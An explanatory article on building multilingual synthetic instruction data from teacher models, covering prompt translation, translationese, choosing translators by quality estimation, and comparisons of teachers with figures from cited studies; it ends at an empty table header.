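# Synthetic instruction data from teacher models: translated prompts, multiple teachers, quality filters and sequential edits

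## How teacher-generated instruction data is made

Synthetic instruction data is text that language models write for training other language models. A training example consists of a *prompt*, which is a request or question, and an *answer*, which is the text that should follow it (many papers call this a completion or response). The *teacher* is the model whose output goes into the data, and the *student* is the model that developers train on that output.

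A student normally begins as a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Such a model continues text and has no particular tendency to do what a request asks. Given bare task descriptions, the original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, as Wang, Kordi and colleagues found in *Self-Instruct* (2022). *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. With x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₛ for the tokens of the answer, training lowers the quantity

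L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's parameters and p_θ for the probability that the student gives to each answer token, after the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, use this same objective whether the answers come from a teacher or from an existing dataset. The sum covers only the answer, so the student learns to write answers and merely reads prompts. Nothing in the formula separates true answers from false ones, and a teacher's factual mistake is a training target like any other token.

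Training on a teacher's text is one kind of distillation, the transfer of ability from one model to another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as the special case of synthetic data in which a stronger model generates the data and developers want to pass on its capability. An older kind of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each token, so it requires access to those probabilities. SFT needs only the finished text, so it also works with a teacher available only through a paid API. The teacher need not be stronger than the student, or even a different model. In Self-Instruct, for example, GPT-3 learned from its own output.

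### Why developers use model-written examples

People write instruction data slowly. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which 2,997 contributors in 119 countries produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages, or about 3,100 per language. Correcting existing text is also slow. *MIDB* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) reports that language experts spent more than 485 person-days revising 36,800 machine-translated examples in 16 languages, or roughly 76 per person per day.

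*Aya Model* (2024) notes that open-ended instruction data from human annotators is far more expensive than data from templates or automatic collection, and that most efforts to collect it have been limited to English. In Singh and colleagues' survey of instruction datasets, English makes up 90% of the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 2 and all of the data in several well-known public datasets, though people speak more than 7,000 languages.

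Model-written data is cheap by comparison. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) paid less than $500 for the 52,000 English examples in *Alpaca*. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) built datasets and small models for 54 low-resource languages at under $50 per language, including training. Dataset size still mattered. Across 14 languages studied closely, a mix of generated and translated data averaging 6.5 million tokens left the student slightly worse at translating into English than before training (35.3 against 37.6 on chrF++, a score of overlap with a reference translation). The full datasets, which had 23 to 77 million tokens and included the teacher's reasoning, raised the score to 44.9.

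The low price also doesn't show how much electricity the teacher uses. Lambert and Luccioni measured the electricity for a complete run, in which a teacher of 32 billion parameters rewrote the answers in existing datasets and smaller students trained on them. For a student of one billion parameters, the run took 16.65 kilowatt-hours, against 7.00 for training on the original answers, and quality barely changed (71% of the teacher's benchmark scores on average, against 69%). For a student of seven billion parameters, using the teacher's answers took more electricity and gave worse results, at 79% against 90%. Replacing good existing answers may therefore not be worth the electricity. Using a teacher is easier to justify for languages and tasks that have no such answers, or when many students can share one dataset.

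### Prompts and answers as two separate factors

Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, write the distribution of the training data as a product. Leaving out their index for the language, it is

P_train(x, y) = P(x) · P_teacher(y | x)

To make a training example, one draws a prompt and has the teacher answer it. The data therefore depends on two distributions. The first is the distribution of prompts, which determines which requests appear, how often, and in what words. The second is the distribution of answers that the teacher gives to each prompt.

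The product P(x) P_teacher(y | x) is useful because most steps in making the data act on only one factor. Choosing, translating and rewriting source prompts all change P(x). Swapping the teacher, or picking the best of several answers, changes only P_teacher(y | x). Mora and colleagues argue that developers have worked mostly on P_teacher(y | x) and treated P(x) as fixed, so even excellent answers stay tied to the topics and phrasing of the original requests.

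Changing the prompts also changes the answers, because the teacher responds to the wording it receives. When Mora and colleagues had a model rephrase translated prompts to sound more natural, the prompts changed by 0.24 and the answers by 0.64, measured as relative edit distance (the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer text). Some of the change in the answers must be chance, because a teacher that samples its words would answer the same prompt somewhat differently each time.

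Filtering changes the distribution of both prompts and answers. If a filter keeps a pair with probability k(x, y), the surviving data follow P(x) · P_teacher(y | x) · k(x, y), rescaled to sum to one, and prompts whose answers often fail the check become rarer. The effect can be large. Mora and colleagues discarded text in the wrong language both after editing prompts and after collecting answers. From about 10,000 Basque prompts, they kept 9,994 training examples when the prompts were only translated, but 5,287 after a model had rewritten the prompts to be harder.

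### Generate, translate, respond

*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) distinguishes three ways to obtain an example in a given language. Most of the earlier multilingual datasets it surveys use one or more of them.

To *generate* an example, developers show the teacher a few sample pairs and have it write a new prompt and answer. In Self-Instruct, the template for this method, Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and had it write more. GPT-3 then identified which new instructions were classification tasks and wrote an input and output for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the output label first, because when it wrote the input first, the inputs leaned towards one label. For grammar checking, for example, it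 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest shared sequence of words, was below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Devine and colleagues use no sample pairs. Their teacher expands 16 broad themes, half of them specific to the language, into topics and then into prompts.

To *translate*, developers machine-translate an English prompt and have the teacher answer it directly in the target language. P(x) is then the distribution of machine-translated English requests, including any translationese (the unnatural wording typical of translated text). Developers can also translate a finished prompt-answer pair, in which case the answer is a translation too. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods. It translates whole pairs where the existing answer is good enough, and elsewhere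 translates only the prompt and collects new answers.

Developers can have the teacher *respond* to prompts that already exist in the target language, for instance in a log of real conversations. The teacher writes only the answers, so the prompt distribution P(x) doesn't change. This method requires a stock of existing prompts, which many languages lack.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) introduced a well-known method that works from answer to prompt. A model reads a web passage written by a person and writes an instruction that the passage could answer. The natural factorisation is then P(y) · P(x | y), where y is the human answer and x is the synthetic prompt.

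### The pipeline, with one request followed through it

Suppose a user has asked in English for a Thanksgiving shopping list, and developers want to turn the request into German training data (an example adapted from Mora and colleagues). A full pipeline has seven steps, though few projects use them all.

| Step | What happens to the request | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seed prompts | Developers select the English request from a collection | P(x) |
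| 2. Translation | A translation model puts it into German but keeps the word "Thanksgiving" | P(x) |
| 3. Prompt edits | A model rewrites the German request, for instance with the German word "Erntedankfest" | P(x) |
| 4. Answers | One or more teachers each write a shopping list in German | P(y \| x) |
| 5. Aggregation | If there are several lists, a procedure selects one or merges them | P(y \| x) |
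| 6. Filters | A check removes the pair if, say, the list came out in English | both |
| 7. Training | The student learns to produce the list from the German request | the student |

In their experiments, Mora and colleagues collected 187,000 English prompts from real users and translated a separate sample of 10,000 into each of 12 languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B then edited the prompts and wrote a single answer to each, so there were no answers to merge. Salamanca and colleagues follow the same order but take answers from three teachers and have a model merge them. Filters often run more than once. Checking prompts right after translation or editing takes little compute and avoids generating answers to bad ones.

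The Thanksgiving request shows why developers should edit prompts before collecting answers. If the German text keeps the word "Thanksgiving", the teacher lists American holiday dishes. If it says "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, the teacher lists bread, fruit, pumpkin and potato dishes. A stronger cultural edit places the request in Germany and replaces the holiday with Christmas, which matters more there. An edit for difficulty asks for a shopping list for the side dishes. Each edit changes what a correct answer would be, so editing after the answer was collected could pair a German Christmas request with a list for an American Thanksgiving.

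The edited prompt also no longer reflects what the original user wanted. This doesn't harm the training data, which is meant to resemble what German speakers ask. But fidelity to the English source is no longer a good test of quality once editing begins.

### From one model's own output to several teachers

The method took its present form in December 2022 with Self-Instruct, which yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances of them. In a sample of 200, an expert judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58% of the outputs to be correct, and 54% of the examples passed on every count. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data nevertheless raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (ROUGE-L again, here against reference answers), close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations. Wang and colleagues suggest that even faulty examples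 mostly had the right format or were partly correct, and it is plausible that such examples would help a model that had barely responded to instructions before. In March 2023 Taori and colleagues simplified the procedure and used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher. They produced Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, one of a family of base models that Meta had just released, for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five team members, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89, though the test was small and measured general helpfulness. Alpaca also invented facts more often than its teacher (it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania), and it picked up the teacher's tendency to give short answers. OpenAI's terms forbade using the data to build competing models, which was one reason why Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research.

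Alpaca's data were entirely in English, and developers elsewhere soon machine-translated them, which Liu and colleagues describe as the common way to make multilingual instruction data. They cite an average error rate of around 30% in Google Translate's output for five low-resource languages, in addition to the mistakes already in the English. The Bactrian-X dataset of 2023 kept the translated instructions but had a model write new answers, and reached 3.4 million examples in 52 languages. Meanwhile, according to *Autodata* (2026), work on English data moved on to stronger teachers and to Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites instructions to make them more complex. Multilingual projects then took up both ideas. Mora and colleagues experimented with edited prompts in 2025, and Tiny Aya used a team of teachers in 2026. *Autodata* has an AI agent design the data and adjust the difficulty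 of tasks according to how a weak and a strong model perform on them.

### How researchers measure the result

Researchers can examine the data directly, or train a student on it and test the student. Four measures recur.

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons a model wins against another model on the same prompts. An *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to compare answers, picks the better answer to each prompt. Mora and colleagues trained one student on plain translated prompts and another on a mix of culturally adapted and harder prompts. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the second student won 67.7% of comparisons on a set of difficult requests. If there were no ties, it lost the other 32.3%, and its margin was 67.7 − 32.3 = 35.4 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives +35.3, presumably from unrounded figures.) Papers do not always specify whether a lead is measured from the other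 model's win rate or from an even 50%. Elsewhere, Mora and colleagues describe a win rate of 57.7% as winning "by 7.7%", which is the distance from 50%. Measured that way, the second student's lead would be 17.7 points.

Mora and colleagues warn that LLM judges may be biased towards translationese because they saw so much of it in training. Their test prompts in languages other than English were also translations. People who compared answers to creative-writing prompts in German and Spanish also favoured the student trained on the edited prompts, but this check covered only 80 prompts and two languages with plentiful data.

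*Accuracy benchmarks* count correct answers to questions with known solutions. In the same experiment, the edited prompts raised accuracy from 52.5% to 57.2% on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many languages, and from 56.2% to 67.3% on school-level mathematics problems. These scores don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they are a poor guide to whether a long answer reads well.

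Researchers here usually measure translation quality with *xCOMET*, a model that scores a translation either against a human reference or from the source text alone, which is a form of quality estimation. They can therefore use it on the machine-translated prompts, which have no reference, and on the student's translations in a standard test. The mixed prompts raised the student's score on that test from 0.786 to 0.810.

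*Perplexity* measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values meaning more predictable. It is the exponential of the average over tokens of −log p, the per-token loss in SFT. Researchers use it as a sign of fluency. In Mora and colleagues' data, translated prompts had a perplexity of 15.3 and culturally adapted ones 12.1, which fits the idea that adaptation removes odd phrasing. But the prompts rewritten for difficulty scored 3.1, and those were long texts that kept adding similar constraints. The scoring model was also the pretrained version of the model that made the edits, so the edited prompts may have scored lower just because the two models are related.

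## Translating prompts into other languages

Developers who lack prompts in a language usually begin with English ones. Papers often use the word "translation" both for *prompt-only translation*, where a teacher writes a new answer in the target language, and for *full-pair translation*, where developers translate the existing English answer as well. With τ for the translator, x for the English prompt and y for its English answer, the training examples are

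prompt-only: (τ(x), y′), where the teacher draws y′ from P_teacher(· | τ(x))

full-pair: (τ(x), τ(y))

The practices differ only in the answer. The student learns to write the answer, so awkward wording is likely to do more harm there than in the prompt. Answers are also usually longer. In the data of Mora and colleagues, translated prompts averaged 406 characters and their answers 2,451, so translating both would involve about seven times as much text as translating only the prompts.

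Full-pair translation doesn't require a teacher that writes the target language well, and it keeps content that someone has already checked, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem. But if the translator gets a prompt wrong, the translated answer may not match it, because that answer was written for the English original. A new answer from a teacher at least fits the mistranslated prompt, since the teacher is responding to that version.

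### Choosing a translator

The best translation system for one language may not be the best for another, and developers rarely have reference translations for their own prompts. Quality estimation (QE) scores translations without references, so developers can translate a sample of prompts with each candidate system, average the QE scores by language, and use the highest-scoring system for each language.

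For a small worked choice, take the scores in Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a family of translation models made from the general-purpose Gemma 3. Professional translators marked the errors in each system's output, and the score adds the errors up by severity, so lower is better. (These are human scores, which QE tries to predict.)

| From English into | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
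|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

TranslateGemma 27B is the clear choice for Marathi and Swahili. In German, the two 27B models perform equally well, so developers who already use Gemma 3 as the teacher could also use it to translate. The 12B model is less than half the size of Gemma 3 27B and does about as well in Marathi and Swahili, but it is worse in German.

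The texts in this test came from literature, news and social media. Prompts are a different kind of text, so developers should score the candidates on a sample of their own prompts. Mora and colleagues found that their translator did slightly worse on prompts from real users, and that its quality there was harder to estimate, because such prompts contain code and non-standard language.

Developers can also use QE to choose among several translations of the same text. If z₁, …, z_N are candidate translations of x, and m(x, z) is the error that the QE model predicts, they keep the zᵢ with the lowest m(x, zᵢ). To make training data for TranslateGemma, Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write N = 128 translations of each source text and a QE model called MetricX to select the best. A further check by Gemini removed badly formatted or erroneous translations.

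For 10,000 prompts, this would mean 1.28 million translations per language. Google reduced the number of translations by first screening a million source texts per language pair with only two translations each, one that took the most probable token at every step and one sampled at random. It kept the texts where the sampled translation scored better by the widest margin, because a translator gains most from training on them. Screening training prompts this way would distort P(x), since it would favour requests that the model translates inconsistently.

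Choosing by QE can also reward traits that improve the score without improving the translation. Google also used MetricX as one of the rewards in TranslateGemma's reinforcement learning. From English into German, the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 for Gemma 3 to 1.19 for TranslateGemma, but the professional translators, who evaluated a different test set, found no improvement. Developers who choose a translator by QE should therefore use a different metric from the one used to train it.

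### Keeping the translator to its task

A prompt is an instruction, so a general-purpose language model asked to translate it may carry it out instead. For example, given "Write a poem about autumn" to translate into Swahili, it might write a poem in fluent Swahili. A language check would miss this error, and the teacher would then receive a poem instead of a request.

Google's recommended prompt for TranslateGemma partly guards against this. It tells the model to act as a professional translator and output only the translation, and it puts the source text at the very end. Developers can also use a dedicated translation model, such as Meta's NLLB, which was not trained to follow instructions. Comparing the length of each output with its source would catch many of the remaining cases, since answers tend to be several times longer than prompts. QE should also help, because an answer, such as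 a poem about autumn, is a poor translation of the request for it.

Code and formulas need to stay unchanged in translation. The language experts who worked with Liu and colleagues found a program in which the translator had translated the keyword "if" into the target language, which can stop the program from compiling. A simple safeguard is to replace each piece of code or mathematics with a placeholder, translate the rest, check that every placeholder appears exactly once, and then restore the originals. In their survey of multilingual datasets, Miranda and colleagues describe sPhinX, whose makers translated only selected portions of each input to preserve its meaning.

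Translating prompts and answers separately, as Chen, Yu and colleagues did in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024), could also make answer labels inconsistent. In a classification task, for example, the label "positive" could become one word in the prompt and a synonym of it in the answer. Using a fixed glossary for labels would prevent this.

It is less clear whether to translate the labels at all. Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, had three models classify reviews in seven languages. When the instructions were in the language of the review, all three models scored higher with English labels than with translated ones. A model based on Llama 3 scored 77.6 with English labels and 70.1 with translated ones. Enomoto and colleagues tested only prompting and did not train any models, so the result may not show which labels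 a student model would learn best from.

Some tasks no longer work once they are translated. A translator may correct the mistakes in a grammar exercise, and a request to put a sentence in capital letters makes no sense in Chinese, which has no capitals. Developers have to drop or rewrite such prompts.

### Translationese and how common it is

Translationese arises when a translator follows the source too closely. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish unnatural phrases from unnatural sentence structure, which was more frequent in their data. In one example, a model translated a German sentence about guitar amplifiers as saying that they "wait with an authenticity", because the German verb for "offer" contains the verb for "wait". A better version said that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

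Li and colleagues asked three professional translators to mark unnatural wording in 500 examples from the training data of ALMA, a family of translation models. Such wording covered more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. These were reference translations from established benchmarks, so even reputable sources can contain unnatural wording.

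Li and colleagues tested whether student models pick up the habit by training translation models on three versions of the same data. The first kept the original references, the second used direct translations by GPT-4, and the third used references that GPT-4 had polished. The translators then ranked the three models' output from 1 (best) to 3.

| Training references | English–Chinese rank | German–English rank |
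|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Translated directly by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The same teacher helped much more when asked to polish than when asked to translate. Li and colleagues suggest that models can write naturally but learn from their training data to translate literally. Removing the 20% of training pairs with the least predictable wording also improved naturalness and estimated quality, but heavier filtering eventually harmed both.

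A good QE score is evidence that a translation preserves the meaning, but the experiment showed that it is only weak evidence that the translation reads well. For English–Chinese, the students trained on direct and on polished translations had almost the same QE score (81.5 and 81.8), although the translators clearly preferred the output of the student trained on polished translations. For German–English, the student with the less natural output even scored slightly higher.

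These students were translators, so the unnatural text was in the answers they learned to write. The findings therefore apply most directly when both prompts and answers are translated. If only the prompts are translated, this can do harm only if the teacher misinterprets an odd prompt or the student is trained only on odd prompts.

Enomoto and colleagues give evidence of the first kind of harm. For non-English tasks, they compared English instructions, machine translations of those instructions, and target-language instructions that native speakers had refined. Across four task settings and three models, the machine-translated instructions scored lower than the natively refined ones in 10 of 12 cases.

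In one task, the English instruction asked for "a simpler Japanese synonym" for a difficult word. Japanese has no articles, so the translation, though correct by ordinary standards, lost the "a" and no longer indicated that one synonym was enough. Models often returned several (five for "patrol car", in one case), and their scores fell.

On this task, all three models did better with English instructions than with translated ones, and best with native ones. The strongest model scored 48.7 with English instructions, 46.1 with translated ones and 52.8 with native ones. A researcher who compared English only with translated instructions would have wrongly concluded that English works best.

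### What a correct translation keeps from English

Even perfectly translated prompts cover the topics that English speakers ask about, so they leave out questions that arise only locally. They also keep the assumptions of the original prompts. For example, Liu and colleagues found a Japanese prompt that asked for three common punctuation marks, but its answer listed English ones. Cultural references carry over too, as with the Thanksgiving shopping list.

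Localisation accounted for 52.7% of the corrections that Liu and colleagues' experts made to translated data, compared with 24.4% for translation defects and 22.9% for errors in content. Student models can also learn the English defaults. An Alpaca model named Spanish as a popular second language in Greece, an answer that Liu and colleagues attribute to data that reflect the United States.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the harm comes from missing local content and how much from damage in translation. For native data, they used prompts and answers that people had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese for the Aya Dataset. They then took an equal number of English pairs from the same project and used translations of both the prompts and the answers. For Russian and Chinese, they added a third version by translating the native pairs into English and back, which keeps the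 local content but passes it through the translator twice.

On CMMLU, a test made from Chinese sources, a student based on Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.3 after training on native data, 70.5 after training on round-trip data and 67.6 after training on data translated from English, with Google Translate as the translator. The score fell 1.8 points when native text went through the translator, and another 2.9 when English content replaced Chinese content. The 1.8-point drop may overstate the damage from ordinary translation, because round-trip text is translated twice.

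Round-trip data beat data from English on this test in all ten combinations of five base models and two translators. On a Russian test it did so in only six of the ten, so the evidence for Russian is much weaker. The Russian training set had only 423 examples.

Mora and colleagues reached a similar result by editing translated prompts. Removing unnatural wording raised accuracy on Global-MMLU from 52.5% to only 53.1%, while adapting the content to local culture as well raised it to 57.9%. Wording mattered more in free writing, where the student trained on the naturalised prompts won 63.8% of comparisons with the one trained on plain translations.

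*WAON* (2025) describes the same problem in models that match images with text. Fine-tuning on English captions translated into Japanese lowered accuracy on a test of Japanese culture from 87.8% to 76.8%, while fine-tuning on captions collected in Japanese raised it to 95.1%. The native collections mentioned Japanese cultural concepts 5 to 12 times as often as the translated one. Matching images with text is far from instruction tuning, but the count shows how much local content translated data can lack.

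### Translated answers against new answers

Translating only the prompts keeps their English topics, but the teacher can then answer directly in the target language instead of having its English answer translated. *Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024), a study of routing prompts among several teachers, tested how much this helps in a side experiment. The researchers used NLLB to translate 10,000 English prompts into the study's other languages. In one arm, Llama 3 answered the English prompts and the researchers translated its answers. In the other, Llama 3 answered the translated prompts directly in each language. The researchers trained the same student model, Aya 23 8B, on the data from each arm and used GPT-4 to compare the results.

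The student trained on direct answers had a win rate 18.3 percentage points higher than the other student's, a relative difference of 48.9%. These figures are consistent with it winning about 55.7% of comparisons, losing 37.4% and tying the rest (37.4 × 1.489 ≈ 55.7). The average covers seven languages, including English, where neither method needed translation, so the difference in the other six was probably larger.

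Direct answers beat translated ones, even though the setup favoured translation in one respect. Llama 3 was the strongest English teacher in the study, and its developers claimed no explicit multilingual support, so the translated answers started from its best language. Even answers from teachers picked at random for each prompt had a 54.4% win rate against the translated ones.

Both arms used translated prompts, so the experiment counts against translated answers and leaves open whether translated prompts do any harm.

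Miranda and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no advantage for new answers. They used a small, 600-million-parameter version of NLLB to translate 10,000 English examples into German, Indonesian and Arabic. In one version they translated both the prompt and the answer. In the other they translated only the prompt, and Gemma 3 27B wrote a new answer. They rated the results with their PG-Score, which combines measurements of the data (diversity, fluency and an LLM judge's rating) with the student model's results on three tests. The score is standardised so that zero is average. Translating both prompt and answer scored 0.85, and translating only the prompt scored 0.80.

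When Gemma 3 translated the prompts before answering them, the score was higher in all three languages. In German, it reached 2.09, against 1.26 and 1.68 for the two versions that used NLLB. (Miranda and colleagues give the average over the three languages as 1.36, though the scores in their main results average 1.19.) They conclude that unnatural prompts hold the method back. But NLLB, the small translator, may also have changed the meaning of some prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

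Odumakinde and colleagues tested the effect of the answers more cleanly, because the same teacher wrote the answers in both arms. In Miranda and colleagues' comparison, the translated answers came from an existing English dataset and the new ones from Gemma, so both the writer and the method differed. Their result still suggests that a capable teacher may not make up for a weak prompt translator.

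### Generate, translate and respond compared

In their main comparison of methods, Miranda and colleagues examine whether translated prompts are worse than other prompts. Each of three teachers produced about 10,000 examples per language with each method: generate, translate and respond. The table gives the PG-Scores, with an equal mix of the three methods in the last column.

| Language | Teacher | Generate | Translate | Respond | Equal mix |
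|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gemma 3 27B | 2.140 | 2.086 | 1.212 | 1.655 |
| German | Aya Expanse 32B | 1.473 | 1.255 | 1.451 | 1.468 |
| German | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.391 | 0.459 | 1.187 | 1.195 |
| Indonesian | Gemma 3 27B | 1.189 | 1.196 | 0.046 | 0.214 |
| Indonesian | Aya Expanse 32B | 0.039 | 0.733 | 1.606 | 1.153 |
| Indonesian | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.146 | 0.089 | 0.155 | 0.182 |
| Arabic | Gemma 3 27B | 0.032 | 0.276 | 0.802 | 0.145 |
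| Arabic | Aya Expanse 32B | −0.276 | 0.148 | −1.349 | −0.058 |
| Arabic | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.867 | −1.025 | −0.215 | −0.964 |

In German, generating was the best method for all three teachers, though it barely beat responding for Aya Expanse. Miranda and colleagues suggest this is because the German sample pairs were of higher quality, which helps when the teacher has to imitate them. For Indonesian and Arabic, they recommend translating or responding.

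The choice between translating and responding depends heavily on the teacher. In Indonesian, responding was the best method for Aya Expanse (1.606) and the worst for Gemma (0.046). In Arabic, it was the worst for Aya Expanse (−1.349) and the best for Gemma (0.802). Averaged over the teachers, translating scores slightly higher than responding in both languages (0.67 against 0.60 in Indonesian, and −0.20 against −0.25 in Arabic), but the differences between teachers are many times larger. Developers would do better to run a small trial with their own teacher than to adopt a rule for the language.

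The methods also differed in more than where the prompts came from. The teacher translated the prompts itself, so Llama's low scores with translated prompts in German and Arabic could reflect poor prompts, poor answers or both. Topics differed too, with about a fifth of the pool of English prompts coming from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of the three student tests consists of translated problems from the same set, which may have given the translated prompts an advantage unrelated to translation. The table doesn't support the idea that translated prompts are always inferior, but it can't show that they are as good as native ones on the same topics.

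### Translated test sets

Many multilingual tests are translated from English. A student trained on translated data could have an advantage on these tests because they repeat the topics and phrasing of its training data. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which translated training data raised scores on translated tests. They also trained eight base models on native or translated pairs and evaluated them on both native and translated tests. The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-7B. The last row gives the total score for 50 questions, each of which GPT-4-Turbo marked from 1 to 5.

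| Test | Origin of the test | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (Russian) | Native | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese) | Native | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Translated | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translated | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| XQuAD (answers from a passage) | Translated | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
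| Open-ended questions | Translated | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

Models trained on native data usually scored higher on the native tests. On translated multiple-choice and mathematics tests, the difference was small or inconsistent, and some other base models did better with translated data. Researchers who used only those tests could conclude that translated pairs are as good as native ones.

But the largest gaps appeared on two tests that are also translations. Both require the student to write an answer, so a test's format seems to matter at least as much as its origin. Students trained on native data did no better than the others on 50 open-ended questions, even though users had written these in the target languages. The large gap on the translated open-ended questions also depended on the judge, and shrank to a slight lead for the bigger models when Command R+ replaced GPT-4-Turbo.

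Translated tests use the same questions in every language, which makes scores comparable, and often no other tests exist. Chen and colleagues could not find a native test of general knowledge even for Spanish. Translation errors also seem to matter little, since their student models' scores on a machine-translated MMLU and a professional human translation were within about a point of each other. This comparison doesn't resolve the concern about content, because both versions use the same questions from English.

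Another possible explanation for the gap is how developers train the student. Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate a hundred times lower made the differences between native and translated data almost disappear on several tests. For some models, the lower rate also erased the gains from native data. Llama 2 7B trained on native data fell from 30.3 to 18.5 on XQuAD, about level with the students trained on translations. Training on eight languages at once closed the gap for some models on CMMLU, but not on XQuAD or the open-ended questions.

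In all of Chen and colleagues' translated data, both the prompts and the answers were translated, so the gaps in their table include the effect of translated answers. The table does not show how well a student model would do with translated prompts and new answers.

If translated tests favour translated data, some of the earlier results become more convincing. Odumakinde and colleagues took their test prompts from an English collection, which should have helped the student trained on translated answers, but it still lost. Mora and colleagues also tested mostly on translations, which should have favoured their baseline of plain translated prompts. Their one native test was Include44, which draws on local school and professional exams. On that test, naturalising the prompts made almost no difference (46.9% against 47.0%), but the mix of culturally adapted and harder prompts raised accuracy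 to 51.8%.

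## What makes a model an effective teacher

Miranda and colleagues' comparison of generating, translating and responding showed large differences between teachers that used the same method. A model is *strong* if it performs well on tests itself, and an *effective teacher* if its data produces good students. Developers often assume that strong models are effective teachers and choose the largest model they can get. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta, which trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on answers from Llama 3.1 405B.

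### Early results in English

Xu and colleagues tested 20 models as teachers. In their main experiment, the teachers answered the same 100,000 prompts, and five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters learned from the answers. Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller teachers from the same family, which Xu and colleagues call the Larger Models' Paradox. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

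The paradox has exceptions. Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in its family, was one of the two best teachers overall. The results also depend on GPT-based judges. In a separate comparison of seven teachers, GPT-4 ranked last, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges gave its student models lower scores because their answers were shorter.

*Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called *performance gap recovered* (PGR). It expresses a student's improvement as a percentage of the improvement in a reference model, which is the same base model after its developer's full training. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and the reference was Meta's instruction-tuned version. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and method, data from GPT-4o recovered 29.5% of the gap, data from Llama 3.1 8B recovered 15.9%, and data from Llama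 3.1 405B recovered only 11.3%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve problems doesn't predict the ability to generate data. But they tested only six teachers, and the three best problem-solvers were also the three best teachers, in the same order. The ranking reversed only among the Llama models, and the reversal depended on the method. When the teachers wrote both prompts and answers, the 405B model recovered 10.1% and the 8B model 22.8%. When they only answered existing prompts, the 405B model did better (24.0% against 19.4%). This suggests that the largest Llama was worse at writing prompts, which affects P(x), than at answering them. Prompt writing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the teachers in Xu and colleagues' study wrote only answers, and the 405B model still did worse than the 70B one.

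### How Polyglot Teachers scores a teacher

Miranda and colleagues extended the question to Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Ten teachers each produced about 10,500 examples per language, split equally among generating, translating and responding. The researchers repeated this three times with different random seeds and trained OLMo 3 7B, an open base model, on each dataset. Across all experiments, they generated over 1.4 million examples and trained 240 students.

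For each teacher and language, the data measure in their PG-Score is

I = ¼ [z(d_x) + z(d_y) + z(−log(1 + PPL)) + z(R)]

Here d_x is the diversity of the prompts and d_y is the diversity of the answers, each measured as the average distance between pairs of embedding vectors. PPL is the perplexity of the answers under the student's base model, and R is an LLM judge's rating from 1 to 5. The function z subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts the four measures on a common scale.

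The student measure, E, is the average of Kim and colleagues' PGR, written as a fraction, over three tests. If s_b is a model's score on test b, then

PGR_b = [s_b(student) − s_b(base)] / [s_b(reference) − s_b(base)]

A value of 1 means that the student improved as much as the reference, which is the OLMo developers' own fine-tuned version. A negative value means that training made the base model worse. The tests cover knowledge with a cultural component, school mathematics, and agreement with human preferences between answers. The final score is

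PG-Score = z(I + E)

The table gives each teacher's PG-Score, averaged over the six languages. The last two columns give the student measure E, averaged from the published results for each language, first with Arabic and then without it.

| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | PG-Score | E, all languages | E, without Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
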